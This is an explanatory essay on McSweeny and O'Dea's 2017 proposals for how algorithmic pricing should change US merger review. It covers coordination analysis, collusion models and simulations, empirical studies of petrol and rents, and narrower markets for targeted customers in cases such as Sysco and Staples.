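# McSweeny and O'Dea on algorithmic pricing and merger review

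## The 2017 article and the merger rules it works within

Many firms now leave some of their pricing to software. A pricing algorithm takes in data on costs, demand, rivals or customers and either recommends a price or sets one without human approval. Most of the legal debate about these programs concerns price fixing. In October 2017, Terrell McSweeny, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and her adviser Brian O'Dea asked how the programs should change merger review, another part of antitrust law. Their seven-page article, *The Implications of Algorithmic Pricing for Coordinated Effects Analysis and Price Discrimination*, appeared in *Antitrust*, a magazine of the American Bar Association.

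One of McSweeny and O'Dea's two proposals is about coordination. Rivals can sometimes keep prices high without agreeing to do so. McSweeny and O'Dea thought software might make that easier, in which case the government might have to look harder at mergers that leave only a few sellers. In a 2026 law student note, *Slaying the Pricing Hydra*, Ogilvie-Thompson quotes their call to "adapt our enforcement approach to keep pace" with the technology.

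The other proposal is about personalized pricing, where a seller uses data on each customer to set that customer's price. Deng and Hernández summarise the point in *Algorithmic Pricing in Horizontal Merger Review*, an article in the Spring 2022 issue of the same magazine. Software that sorts customers finely by what they will pay can justify judging a merger within a much smaller group of buyers, such as shoppers without a car, in McSweeny and O'Dea's example. Using a smaller group makes it more likely that the merger will turn out to hurt somebody.

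McSweeny had been an FTC commissioner since April 2014. According to her FTC biography, she had earlier held posts in the White House, the Senate and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which shares merger review with the FTC.

### The Oxford speech

McSweeny had discussed some of these issues five months earlier in *Algorithms and Coordinated Effects* (2017), a speech she gave at Oxford on 22 May, speaking for herself rather than the commission. She was concerned that algorithms may make overt collusion more effective, help rivals coordinate without an agreement, and let sellers charge some groups of customers more.

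McSweeny's example of the first was a real case, the price-fixing charges that the Justice Department brought in 2015 over posters sold online. Later that week, the FTC and the Justice Department described how the scheme worked in a note for *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017), an OECD roundtable of competition authorities. One seller programmed its software to go just below the lowest price offered by anyone outside the scheme, and the other seller's software matched that price. People had made the agreement and used software to carry it out, so existing law could readily be applied. McSweeny worried that such schemes would become more common and harder to detect, because software can react to changes in the market without the conspirators having to talk again.

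Her second concern starts from the prisoner's dilemma. All the firms in a market earn more if they all keep prices high, but each can earn even more by undercutting the rest. McSweeny said many markets stay competitive because firms collectively fail to solve this problem, and that antitrust law encourages the failure, including by sending executives to prison for colluding. On this view, customers benefit from the limits of human price-setters, and a program that handles more data and reacts faster might remove those limits. She called the concern "still largely theoretical", though she thought a mathematical model and some reports from European petrol stations made it more than fanciful.

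Still, she said, "We shouldn't outlaw pricing algorithms," and she ranked algorithms with the printing press for their contribution to the economy. She proposed that if research found that the programs lower the barriers to coordination, enforcers might need to be more aggressive about coordination when they review mergers. She also expected technologists to play a larger part in cases.

Maureen Ohlhausen, the FTC's acting chairman, also gave a talk on algorithmic pricing the next evening, *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?* (2017). In a footnote to their note to the OECD, the agencies excluded mergers as beyond its scope. McSweeny and O'Dea's article addressed mergers.

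### How the agencies judge a merger

Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a merger if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Because of the word "may", the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission do not have to show that harm is certain. They compare what will probably happen if the merger goes ahead with what will probably happen if it does not. In 2017 they did this under their *Horizontal Merger Guidelines* (2010), which covered mergers between competing firms and which they have since replaced.

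The agencies usually have to define a relevant market, the set of products, places and customers in which they will judge the merger's effect. They check a candidate market with the hypothetical monopolist test, in which they consider whether a single firm controlling everything in that market would profit from a small but significant and lasting price rise, usually five percent. The market is valid if the firm would profit. Otherwise, too many customers could buy elsewhere, and the market is too narrow.

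The Guidelines give an example, and the arithmetic behind it is worth doing. Products A and B each sell for $100, cost $60 per extra unit, and sell 1,200 units. For every dollar that A adds to its price, it loses thirty sales: ten to B and twenty to products outside the candidate market. B is in the same position. While A has its own owner, raising its price by *x* dollars gives a profit of

(40 + *x*)(1,200 − 30*x*) = 48,000 − 30*x*²

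and any increase loses money. Now put both products under one owner, who raises both prices together. The sales that A loses to B come back as sales that B loses to A, so each product loses only twenty units per dollar, and the profit on each is

(40 + *x*)(1,200 − 20*x*) = 48,000 + 400*x* − 20*x*²

which is highest at *x* = 10. The monopolist would charge $110, a rise of ten percent, so A and B together form a valid market. They do so even though two thirds of the customers who leave either product, when its price alone goes up, go outside that market altogether. A relevant market can be a good deal narrower than what people in the trade would call "the market".

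Several markets of different sizes may pass the test for the same merger. When the agencies relied on market shares, they usually chose the smallest market, reasoning that shares in a wide market exaggerate the importance of distant substitutes. For example, a merger of two motorcycle makers looks trivial in a market that includes cars.

The agencies use market shares to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), squaring each firm's percentage and adding the results. Four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent give an HHI of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. Under the 2010 rules, a market below 1,500 was unconcentrated and one above 2,500 was highly concentrated. The agencies ordinarily ended their inquiry if the increase was less than 100 points. If the increase was more than 200 points and left the market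 highly concentrated, they presumed the merger would be harmful, and the firms could try to rebut that presumption.

A merger's measured effect on concentration can depend heavily on where the market boundary is drawn. Two firms that each have 5 percent of a wide market add only 50 points by merging. If they each have 25 percent of a narrower market within it, they add 1,250 points there, and the merged firm's 50 percent share alone contributes 2,500. The agencies normally challenge a merger that is likely to harm competition in *any* relevant market, whatever its effect in the others.

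### Price discrimination and targeted customers

Customers can themselves mark the edge of a market. Economists speak of price discrimination when a seller charges different customers different prices for reasons other than cost. The phrase sounds like an accusation, but the practice can help buyers, and McSweeny used a cinema to explain how. A screening costs $20. Hannah would pay $14 to see the film and Emily would pay $8. At a price of $14 only Hannah comes, and the cinema takes $14. At $8 both come, and it takes $16. No single price covers the cost, so the cinema does not show the film. If it can charge Hannah $14 and Emily $8 it takes $22, and the screening goes ahead. (Her answer to how a cinema manages this was $8 popcorn.)

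The result depends on the cost, though. If the screening costs $12 instead, the cinema's best single price is $8, at which it sells both tickets and makes a $4 profit. If it can price discriminate, the same two people see the film, but Hannah pays $6 more. McSweeny expected algorithms to bring more price discrimination and thought the effect on consumers would depend on the particular market and algorithm.

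The agencies were less worried in their note to the OECD, where they described algorithmic price discrimination as unlikely to raise competition concerns if it uses no data from competitors. That is compatible with the article's second proposal, which is about whom a merger can hurt once sellers are able to discriminate and does not treat price discrimination as an offence.

The 2010 Guidelines already covered targeted price increases in general terms. Raising prices for everyone may fail because too many customers would leave, while the same increase may succeed if it targets a group with fewer alternatives. Such targeting typically requires two conditions. Sellers must be able to charge the targeted customers a different price, either by identifying them or by offering products that lead them to sort themselves. Those customers must also be unable to avoid the higher price through arbitrage,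 for instance by buying from customers who paid less.

In the Guidelines' example, many users of glass containers would switch to plastic or metal if glass became more expensive, but makers of baby food would not. If a hypothetical monopolist could raise prices for baby-food makers separately and stop them from buying through others, the agencies could define a market for glass containers used to pack baby food. They called this a price discrimination market, or a market for targeted customers, and said they would use one only where they saw a realistic prospect of harm to the group. Where sellers negotiate each price individually, the market can be as small as a single customer. In practice, the agencies often grouped customers by type because combined shares better predict a merger's effects.

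So McSweeny and O'Dea did not need a new legal category. The baby-food maker is a business buyer that any supplier can recognise. Pricing software might also let sellers pick out such groups among ordinary shoppers.

### Coordination, and why merger review has to deal with it

Once the agencies have defined a market, they look for two kinds of harm. The first is unilateral effects, which come from the merged firm alone. If the owners of A and B merge, the new firm raises both prices to $110, even if no other company changes its behaviour. The key figure is the diversion ratio, the share of customers leaving one product after a price rise who switch to a particular rival. The ratio from A to B is one third.

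A merger has coordinated effects when it makes it easier for the remaining sellers to align their conduct. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission included three kinds of behaviour in this category. Firms may negotiate an explicit understanding. They may reach an unspoken one and punish any firm that departs from it. Or each firm may respond to its rivals in its own interest, without aiming to retaliate, and together these responses leave all of them with little reason to cut prices.

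Usually only explicit collusion is illegal by itself. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits a "contract", "combination" or "conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and a firm that raises its price after seeing a competitor do so has made none of these. Lawyers call this tacit collusion, which is misleading because it requires no agreement.

It happens mainly where sellers are few. In Ogilvie-Thompson's example, 100 firms share a market equally, and one cuts its price and gains a fifth more business. Each of the others loses about 0.2 percent of its sales and will hardly notice. If there are only three firms, the same gain takes 10 percent of sales from each of the other two. They will match the cut, and because the first firm knows this, it may never cut its price.

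Iacobucci (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing, Anticompetitive Counterfactuals, and Antitrust Law*, gives two reasons why the law tolerates tacit collusion. First, it is difficult in many markets because firms have to settle on a price without discussing it, notice when someone undercuts it, and punish whoever did. When demand fluctuates, a firm that loses sales cannot easily tell whether a rival has undercut it or customers have just stopped buying. Second, courts have no good remedy. Stephen Breyer, then a lower-court judge, thought it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy", since a court would have to order a firm to price as though its rivals would not react.

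The law therefore tries to prevent the conditions for tacit collusion, chiefly by stopping mergers that would leave markets too concentrated. The agencies told the OECD that they police interdependent pricing mostly this way, and that algorithms gave them no reason to change. But if software makes coordination easy where it used to be hard, Iacobucci's first reason for tolerance weakens, though the second does not, and merger review has more coordination to prevent.

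One other possibility is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition". Mazumdar (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, argues that Section 5 can apply to collusive conduct without proof of an agreement, though appeals courts have narrowed it by holding tacit collusion lawful. McSweeny and O'Dea wrote that Section 5 "may be the only current tool available" against individual instances of algorithmic collusion.

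Under section 7 of the 2010 Guidelines (unrelated to Section 7 of the Clayton Act), the agencies were likely to challenge a merger over coordination if it significantly increased concentration and left the market at least moderately concentrated, if the market showed signs of being vulnerable to coordination (listed in section 7.2), and if they had a credible basis for thinking the merger might make it more vulnerable. The agencies presumed a market was vulnerable if firms had fixed prices there before, unless conditions had changed significantly since. Otherwise, they considered how quickly and confidently each firm could see its rivals' moves and how soon the rivals would respond, because a price cut wins little business if everyone matches it at once. Similar products and small, frequent sales make coordination easier, while large long-term contracts make it harder because one secret discount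 can win a lot of business before anyone reacts. Coordination is also harder in a market with a "maverick", a firm with a habit of disrupting the others.

This requires judgement because, as Deng and Hernández point out, the theory of collusion does not yield a single prediction about what a market will do, so there is no calculation like the one that produced $110. The agencies cannot use a checklist to show a court that coordination will occur, what form it will take or how much it will cost. *Are we there yet* (2025) suggests this is part of the reason they may have brought fewer coordinated-effects cases than unilateral ones. The 2010 Guidelines, however, allowed a challenge without specific evidence of how the coordination would work, provided the danger was real. Two of the signs on their list are how fast rivals can see a price change and how fast they can respond, and pricing software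 directly affects both.

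## How pricing algorithms could change the analysis of coordination after a merger

Pricing software could help firms with each part of tacit collusion (settling on a price, noticing when a firm undercuts it, and punishing that firm), though it would probably help with some parts more than others.

Of the ways pricing software might help competitors coordinate, helping them settle on a price is the least certain. McSweeny took two possibilities from *Virtual Competition*, a 2016 book by Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke. Competitors might all use pricing software from one company, or each might choose its own program and the programs might gradually raise prices without anybody planning it.

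Software's role in detecting price cuts is easier to see. A program can check public prices continuously. Where prices are secret, Iacobucci expects that a sophisticated program could infer a rival's price cut from its own firm's results and from data on costs and demand. The program can then respond at once, leaving the rival little to gain from the cut. One contributor to the OECD's 2017 roundtable concluded that firms could sustain coordination in less concentrated markets than before.

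McSweeny and O'Dea proposed closer scrutiny of mergers, which can work even when firms have made no agreement that could be prosecuted. *Oligopoly Coordination, Economic Analysis* explains that the Clayton Act covers mergers that make coordination more likely or more effective, even if the coordination itself would be legal.

### Which mergers matter when firms respond faster

A small calculation illustrates how response time matters for mergers. It uses invented numbers and the textbook model of repeated price competition, and does not come from the 2017 article.

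Suppose *n* identical firms sell the same product. At the monopoly price they earn *M* between them in each period, or *M*/*n* each. A firm that charges slightly less takes every customer and earns *M*, but only for one period. Then the others respond, everyone prices at cost from then on, and profits are zero. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives one period from now. Keeping to the high price is worth

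*M*/*n* × (1 + *d* + *d*² + …) = *M* / (*n*(1 − *d*))

and cheating is worth *M*. So collusion can last if *d* is at least 1 − 1/*n*.

If *d* is 0.78, five firms cannot collude, because they would need a *d* of at least 0.80. Four firms can, because they need only 0.75. A merger from five firms to four would therefore make collusion possible.

Now suppose that software halves the time rivals take to respond. Halving the period raises *d* to the square root of 0.78, about 0.883. Up to eight firms can now collude, since eight need a *d* of 0.875, but nine cannot because they need 0.889. The merger from five firms to four therefore no longer affects whether they can collude, while a merger from nine to eight would make collusion possible.

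Under the 2010 Guidelines, the agencies would have presumed harm when two of five equal firms merged, which raises the HHI from 2,000 to 2,800. A merger of two of nine equal firms raises it from about 1,111 to 1,358, which the Guidelines classed as unconcentrated. The agencies would have challenged the first merger, which no longer mattered for coordination, and allowed the second.

The model makes strong assumptions: products and costs are identical, demand is steady, firms detect every price cut after one period, punishment never ends, and the merged firm is no different from its rivals. If *d* reflected only interest, at 10 percent a year, it would be about 0.998 for firms that respond within a week, and more than 500 of them could collude. Since firms compete in markets with far fewer sellers, *d* must also reflect other factors, such as the chance that conditions change and the understanding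 collapses. The condition also establishes only that firms could sustain collusion once it began. They would still need a way to start colluding, and responding quickly does not by itself provide one.

### The evidence in 2017

McSweeny had three pieces of evidence in 2017, and none of them settled that problem.

In one case, David Topkins and others fixed the prices of posters sold on Amazon Marketplace from September 2013 until about January 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice in *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing* (2015). Topkins agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine. Software carried out the agreement, but people decided what to charge, which is difficult to do through tacit collusion.

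In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, presented in 2016, the economist Bruno Salcedo models firms that commit to their pricing algorithms for a while, may discover how competitors' algorithms work, and can then revise their own. For certain ranges of the model's parameters, every equilibrium leads to joint profits close to a monopolist's in the long run. A firm benefits from having a readable algorithm, because a rival that can see how the algorithm will react can see what it would gain by raising its own price. McSweeny noted that the result depends on firms being able to decode each other's algorithms. Salcedo had also modeled a version in which firms could hide their algorithms, and they chose not to.

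The remaining evidence came from petrol stations. The Danish energy company OK had hired a2i Systems, a maker of pricing software, in 2011 after a decade-long price war. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that stations using the software in a pilot study had margins 5 percent higher on average, which would add half a cent to a margin of 10 cents a litre. McSweeny pointed out that using such software is not in itself an antitrust violation and that the higher margins might have come from better price discrimination rather than coordination. The head of one AI pricing firm had described its product as "about making margin on people who don't care".

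*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that a single firm with a superior algorithm can also trigger higher prices in a competitive market without collusion. To tell this effect apart from collusion, researchers needed to compare stations with and without competitors, and cases where one competitor used the software with cases where all of them did.

### Simulations with learning programs

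*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues, 2020) examines how programs would find a high price in the first place. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how well each price pays off after each set of recent prices. Each program usually picked the price with the best estimate and sometimes experimented. They sold competing products in a simulated market, could not communicate, and had not been told to collude.

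Prices settled well above the competitive level. The programs captured about 85 percent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made over competition when there were two firms, 64 percent with three, and 56 percent with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices went back up over the next several periods. So the programs had learned a form of punishment for price cuts, as well as how to keep prices high. But the market was simple and stable, and learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, more than most sellers could sustain while making mistakes.

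Language models need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a similar market, and the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high prices went. That makes the result harder to generalise and would also complicate a merger investigation, since an innocent-looking sentence in a prompt could affect whether a market is competitive.

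### Petrol stations and apartment buildings

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied the effect of pricing software in a real market, German petrol retail, after the software became widely available there in 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that the team used public price data from the German Market Transparency Unit for Fuels. The data did not show which stations had the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station priced. Because a station might also adopt software when its margins were already changing, they used adoption decisions by the brand's headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

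In *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (2024), the economist Joseph Harrington quotes the main result of a study of pricing algorithms at gas stations. Adopting an algorithm raised margins only at stations that had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose "only if all stations adopt". In a 2020 version of the study, margins rose 28 percent in two-station markets where both stations adopted and did not change where only one did. The increase began about a year after adoption.

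This is much stronger evidence than the Danish pilot. Stations without competitors did not gain, though they should have if the software raised margins only through better price discrimination. Nor did margins rise where only one of two stations adopted, as they should have if one superior algorithm were enough. The year's delay would be expected if the programs had to learn. But adoption is still inferred, and the study cannot show what the programs were doing internally. Harrington also treats this as a case of competitors using the same supplier's software, again a2i's, so it does not establish that independently designed programs learn to collude in real markets.

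The evidence on rents is more mixed. In a 2023 study, Calder-Wang and Kim found that apartment buildings with pricing software raised rents more than other buildings in booms and lowered them in busts, which looks like better pricing. They also found that as more buildings in a market used software, rents could also rise at buildings without it.

### When people can choose the software

Managers usually choose a program and can override it, so some researchers have tested people and software together. Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2024), in *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, describe a small experiment they ran with Egor Kudriavtcev. MBA students specialising in pricing played a market simulation for two weeks, with three anonymous sellers in each market. Each student sold in two markets at once. In one, they had to type in every price. In the other, they could also use simple rules, such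 as matching the lowest competitor's price or staying a fixed amount below it, within a minimum and maximum they set.

Prices were above the competitive level in both markets, but significantly higher where students could use rules, even though no artificial intelligence was involved. The gap was larger in the second week. The most popular rule was to match the lowest price. This discourages price cuts, although it sounds competitive, and a seller who knows that the others will follow an increase has a reason to try one. Students also used the minimum price to stop prices from spiralling down.

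*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a less worrying result from an experiment in which participants could choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. The researchers found only limited evidence that the algorithm helped collusion under these conditions. Between 45 and 86 percent of participants used it, depending on the treatment and the stage of the game. More used it when it only recommended a price than when it took over the decision, and fewer used it as they gained experience. An experiment that gives every seller an algorithm may therefore overstate how much algorithms help collusion when sellers can decline them.

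### Better forecasts can undermine collusion

In a 2019 model, Miklós-Thal and Tucker showed that better information can make it harder for firms to coordinate, contrary to the assumption behind the proposal for closer scrutiny. Sellers in the model compete repeatedly and use data to forecast changes in demand. Better forecasts let them tailor their prices, which is profitable. But if they can see a boom coming, each seller is more tempted to undercut the others during it, when there are more customers to win. Unless sellers are very patient, they have to keep the collusive price below the monopoly level in booms to prevent undercutting.

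The earlier example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Take the four firms with a discount factor of 0.78, and suppose demand varies at random around an average. If nobody can see a boom coming, the firms compare average gains from cheating with average future losses, and collusion holds. If they can forecast it perfectly, collusion at the monopoly price survives only as long as profits in the boom are no more than

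*d* / ((1 − *d*)(*n* − 1)) = 0.78 / (0.22 × 3) ≈ 1.18

times the average. A boom of 20 percent is enough to break it. However, the software that makes the forecast may also respond faster. At a discount factor of 0.883 the limit is about 2.5 times the average, and a boom of 20 percent no longer causes any trouble. So Miklós-Thal and Tucker's result is a good reason not to assume that software helps collusion, but it is not a reason to assume that it does not. They recommend asking what a particular algorithm does, and worry more about those that mainly follow competitors' prices than about those that forecast demand.

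Deng and Hernández apply the same caution to mergers. Transparency is usually listed as a condition that favours collusion, but they cite research on cartels that limited how much information members exchanged, because a firm that knows more about the market can also find better opportunities to cheat.

### Competitors with the same supplier

Deng and Hernández also describe a merger in which one of the two firms is the only firm in its market that does not use a particular company's pricing software. After the merger, every firm in the market might use it. Higher prices then seem likely, since the supplier knows that its program will be competing against itself.

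Harrington found that this does not follow. In the model in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022), a supplier designs a pricing program to make as much money as possible from licensing it, and two competing firms decide separately whether to buy it. If the program charged high prices on average, a firm could profit by declining to buy it and undercutting a rival that had. The supplier would lose sales, so it leaves the average price unchanged. Instead, it makes prices more sensitive to demand, so they rise further when demand is strong and fall further when it is weak. Although Harrington concludes that outsourcing "does not reduce competition", it still harms consumers in the model, because they lose more from the higher prices than they gain from the lower ones.

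In that model, a firm that buys the program has to charge the prices the program sets. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, let firms ignore the recommendations, but the supplier threatens to cut off those that do. They again found that the supplier does not build in a higher average price, even though it could get firms to accept one. They disclose that a defendant in litigation over such software had retained Harrington, and that nobody connected with the case funded or reviewed the work.

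These results depend on firms adopting the software independently. In *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, Harrington shows that if firms coordinate their adoption, the supplier in effect manages a cartel. Users' average price then increases with the share of firms that use the program, which does not happen when firms adopt it independently. The German margins look more like the coordinated case, though programs that learn from competitors' prices might produce the same pattern without an agreement.

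In a merger review, the agencies would want to know how the supplier's program uses each client's data. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, compare programs that are allowed to respond to changes in a competitor's demand with programs that are not. Sharing this information makes sellers' prices move together more, especially when the sellers use the same supplier. Prices that move together are therefore poor evidence of collusion on their own.

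### Whether to intervene sooner or give up

Michal Gal and Daniel Rubinfeld go further than McSweeny and O'Dea. In *Algorithms, AI and Mergers* (2024) and a summary of it, *The Impact of Algorithms and AI on Merger Policy*, they argue that the agencies' concentration thresholds are based on the assumption that coordination is unlikely in markets with four or more firms. They say the thresholds might need to be lowered where algorithmic coordination is a serious risk. They would also give less weight to differences between firms, which usually make coordination harder, because software can help a firm predict how a dissimilar competitor will behave. Iacobucci reports that they would have the agencies ask whether a merger gives a firm data that would help sustain coordination, or spreads a particularly powerful pricing tool.

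Iacobucci thinks this is sensible for now. But if pricing software becomes so good that firms charge the monopoly price however many of them there are, blocking a merger would not affect prices and might prevent useful cost savings. Iacobucci concludes that merger review should first get stricter and later more lenient. This would be true even if regulators learned to police prices directly, perhaps by using AI to work out the competitive price and fining firms that exceeded it, because high prices would then not occur with or without the merger.

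The usual answer is that coordination before a merger can be unstable or fall short of the monopoly price, so a merger can still make things worse. Iacobucci accepts this for present markets but expects both problems to shrink as software improves. Even then there would be exceptions, such as large one-off contracts that firms win by sealed bids, and markets where firms' costs differ greatly.

The argument is sound, but the evidence is far from showing that its conditions are met. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, profits fell as the number of firms grew, so a merger from four firms to three could still raise prices even though the programs were already colluding. In the nine-firm example, faster responses changed which mergers mattered, but some still mattered and others did not. This supports Gal and Rubinfeld's lower thresholds in markets where there is specific evidence about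 the software. A lower threshold for every market that uses pricing software is harder to justify, given the results on forecasting and shared suppliers.

### Measuring coordination, and what to do about it

Even if the agencies examine coordination more closely, they still have to persuade a judge. *Are we there yet* notes that courts have been sceptical of predictions that firms will coordinate after a merger when there is no evidence that they were coordinating before it. It reviews recent attempts to estimate how mergers affect coordination, mostly using the American beer market, where the Justice Department allowed the second- and third-largest brewers, Miller and Coors, to combine their US businesses in 2008.

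Miller and Weinberg (2017) estimated how much weight the combined brewer gave to the profits of its main rival, Anheuser-Busch InBev, when it set its own prices. The weight would be zero without coordination and 100 percent with perfect coordination, and they estimated it at 25 to 37 percent. Prices were 6 to 8 percent higher than they would have been without coordination. For Coors, cost savings and unilateral effects together would have raised prices by 3 percent, but with coordination the increase was 10 percent.

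Later work turned this into a way to predict the effects of mergers. One firm leads by announcing a price, and the others follow as long as following is worth more than undercutting. The leader can raise the price only until the follower most tempted to undercut would do so, so economists can calculate whether a merger would make that firm more or less tempted. Cost savings can make coordination worse if they go to the firm that was holding the price down. And if prices are already well above the competitive level in a concentrated market, a merger may raise them by less than unilateral effects alone would suggest, which is a limited version of Iacobucci's point.

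The method's drawback for McSweeny and O'Dea's proposal is that it works only if firms are already coordinating and the agencies can tell which ones. It cannot predict that a merger will start coordination in a market that had none, as the merger from five firms to four did in the example above.

The agencies could learn more by examining the programs, but the merging firms may not be free to show them to each other. Coutts (2023), in *Mergers, Acquisitions and Merger Control in an Algorithmic Pricing World*, warns that a firm may break the rules against sharing sensitive information with a competitor if it shows its pricing algorithm to a prospective buyer. If the deal falls through, the buyer still knows how its rival sets prices. Merging firms may therefore have to change how they investigate each other. Coutts compared merger control in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia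 and found it broadly adequate, but thought authorities might need to change how they assess coordination, including in markets they would once have considered too complex or fragmented for it.

Coutts also thought remedies might need rethinking. The usual remedy is to have the merging firms sell part of their business to another competitor. Deng and Hernández point out that if the sale includes a pricing algorithm, the buyer may retrain it on its own data, and nobody can be sure what prices the algorithm will then set. The staff who understand the algorithm might have to move to the buyer with it, so that the merged firm does not keep people who know exactly how its new competitor will respond to a price change. But the merged firm may need those people to achieve the savings it used to justify the deal.

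## When personalized prices justify a narrower market

McSweeny and O'Dea's other proposal concerns a merged firm that raises prices without coordinating with rivals, but only for customers who have nowhere else to go. The 2010 Guidelines already required identifiable customers and limits on resale for this kind of price discrimination. *The Implications of Algorithmic Pricing for Coordinated Effects Analysis and Price Discrimination* also lists some market power, because a seller that others can undercut on every sale has no margin to vary. Software matters most for identifying the customers.

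At Oxford, McSweeny said that price discrimination works just as well on customers who care very much about price but have no practical way to shop elsewhere as it does on customers who are careless about money.

### Shoppers without cars

Deng and Hernández retell the article's main example, in which five retailers sell a product, three from shops within a reasonable drive and two online. People with cars can buy from all five, while people without cars will mostly consider the two online sellers. If the online sellers merge and charge everyone the same price, the number of competitors falls from five to four. But if their software can predict who owns a car and price accordingly, the agencies could define a market for customers without one, and the merger would create a monopoly in that market.

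With equal shares, the HHI among shoppers without cars rises from 5,000 to 10,000. The agencies would not have needed this narrower market to challenge the merger, because the HHI in the wide market rises from 2,000 to 2,800, enough for them to presume harm. The narrower market matters more if there are ten equal sellers, eight with shops and two online. The merger then raises the overall HHI from 1,000 to 1,200, which the Guidelines classed as unconcentrated, but shoppers without cars still go from two sellers to one.

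The software has to be fairly accurate, though not perfect. Suppose the product sells for $100 and costs $60, and the merged firm charges $110 to anyone its software labels as carless. The firm gains $10 on each correct label. If the shopper does have a car and drives to a shop instead, the firm loses the $40 it would have earned. The price increase is profitable only if more than four out of five labels are right. It also fails if shoppers without cars can easily get a friend to order for them at the lower price.

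### A group that nobody would think to look for

An investigator would naturally ask about car ownership when some sellers are online and others are not. McSweeny and O'Dea also describe a case where the agencies might define a market for politically liberal buyers of a product, or for conservative ones. They admit that this "might sound odd" and that an investigator would have little reason beforehand to suspect that politics mattered. The usual evidence might not reveal it either, because a diversion ratio for the whole firm averages over customer groups with very different alternatives.

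Some invented numbers show how. Sellers A and B plan to merge. Of the customers who would leave A after a price rise, 20 percent are liberals, and 80 percent of those liberals would go to B. Only 10 percent of the other departing customers would. The overall diversion ratio is

0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 10% = 24%

If B earns $40 on each sale, the merged firm recovers an average of $9.60 for every customer who leaves A, but $32 when that customer is a liberal and $4 otherwise. The 24 percent average is the right figure for predicting what the firm will do if it has to charge everybody the same price. A firm that can identify liberals has a much stronger reason to raise their price.

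The average may also give the vulnerable group too little weight, because it counts only customers who leave, and people with few alternatives tend to stay and pay the higher price.

McSweeny and O'Dea concede that, under their approach, problems may arise in markets that are quite small compared with total sales of the product, and that both the government and the merging firms would have to spend more on the investigation. Dividing customers into more markets also makes an agency more likely to find harm in at least one of them. That is a good reason to divide them if the harm is real, but the merging firms could reasonably worry that the agency will keep dividing until it finds a number that suggests harm.

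### Courts had already protected large buyers

Firms had made that complaint in court before the article appeared. Judge Amit Mehta stopped Sysco from merging with US Foods on 23 June 2015, according to Compass Lexecon (2015), the consultancy whose economist testified for the FTC. Both companies were broadline distributors, which supply restaurants, hospitals and other kitchens with a wide range of food. The FTC (2015) described them as the only two with national reach.

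Economists Incorporated's *FTC Challenge Halts Sysco US Foods Merger* explains that Sysco and US Foods could charge customers different prices based on location. The judge accepted the FTC's initial case in a market for national customers and in several local markets. He also rejected Sysco's offer to sell assets to a competitor with 5 percent of the national market. Sysco (2015) had objected that the FTC's expert never identified specific customers the merged company could target, and that "national customer" was an administrative label with no economic significance.

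The following year the FTC stopped Staples from buying Office Depot for $6.3 billion. Midpage's *Federal Trade Commission v. Staples* (2016) describes the FTC's market as consumable office supplies, such as pens and paper, sold to businesses that spent at least $500,000 a year. An economist for the FTC used spending data from 81 of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, to estimate market shares of 47.3 percent for Staples and 31.6 percent for Office Depot. The merger would have raised the HHI from about 3,270 to 6,265. The FTC (2016) also told the court about a poster in the Staples chief executive's office showing that the two companies between them already supplied 94 of the Fortune 100.

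The CPI Antitrust Chronicle (2016) reports that the companies called this market "gerrymandered" and "made-for-litigation", but the judge accepted it as a market for targeted customers. Perkins Coie's *FTC Blocks Merger Between Staples and Office Depot* points out that Sysco and Staples were the first two cases the FTC won in court on behalf of major national corporations, which people had assumed could protect themselves.

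These cases give McSweeny and O'Dea more legal support than evidence, since a supplier does not need software to notice that a customer is a very large company. Staples' own website is a closer parallel. *Personalized Pricing* (Antonie, Bruno and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in 2012, Staples reportedly offered lower prices to online shoppers who lived closer to competitors' stores. Shoppers with fewer alternatives nearby therefore paid more, much like those without cars in the example.

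### How many markets, and how to find them

The number of possible markets grows quickly as an algorithm uses more data. Deng and Hernández imagine an algorithm that considers car ownership, income, purchase history and whether the customer is a student. If each trait has two possible values, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations and potentially 16 markets. With three values each, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations.

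Testing so many groups separately would make false alarms likely. Suppose a test wrongly finds harm in 5 percent of harmless markets, and its errors are independent. In a merger that harms nobody, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56 percent with 16 markets and 98 percent with 81. An agency that searches through dozens of groups therefore needs another reason to believe that the merger would harm the group it picks, such as an explanation of why those customers lack alternatives.

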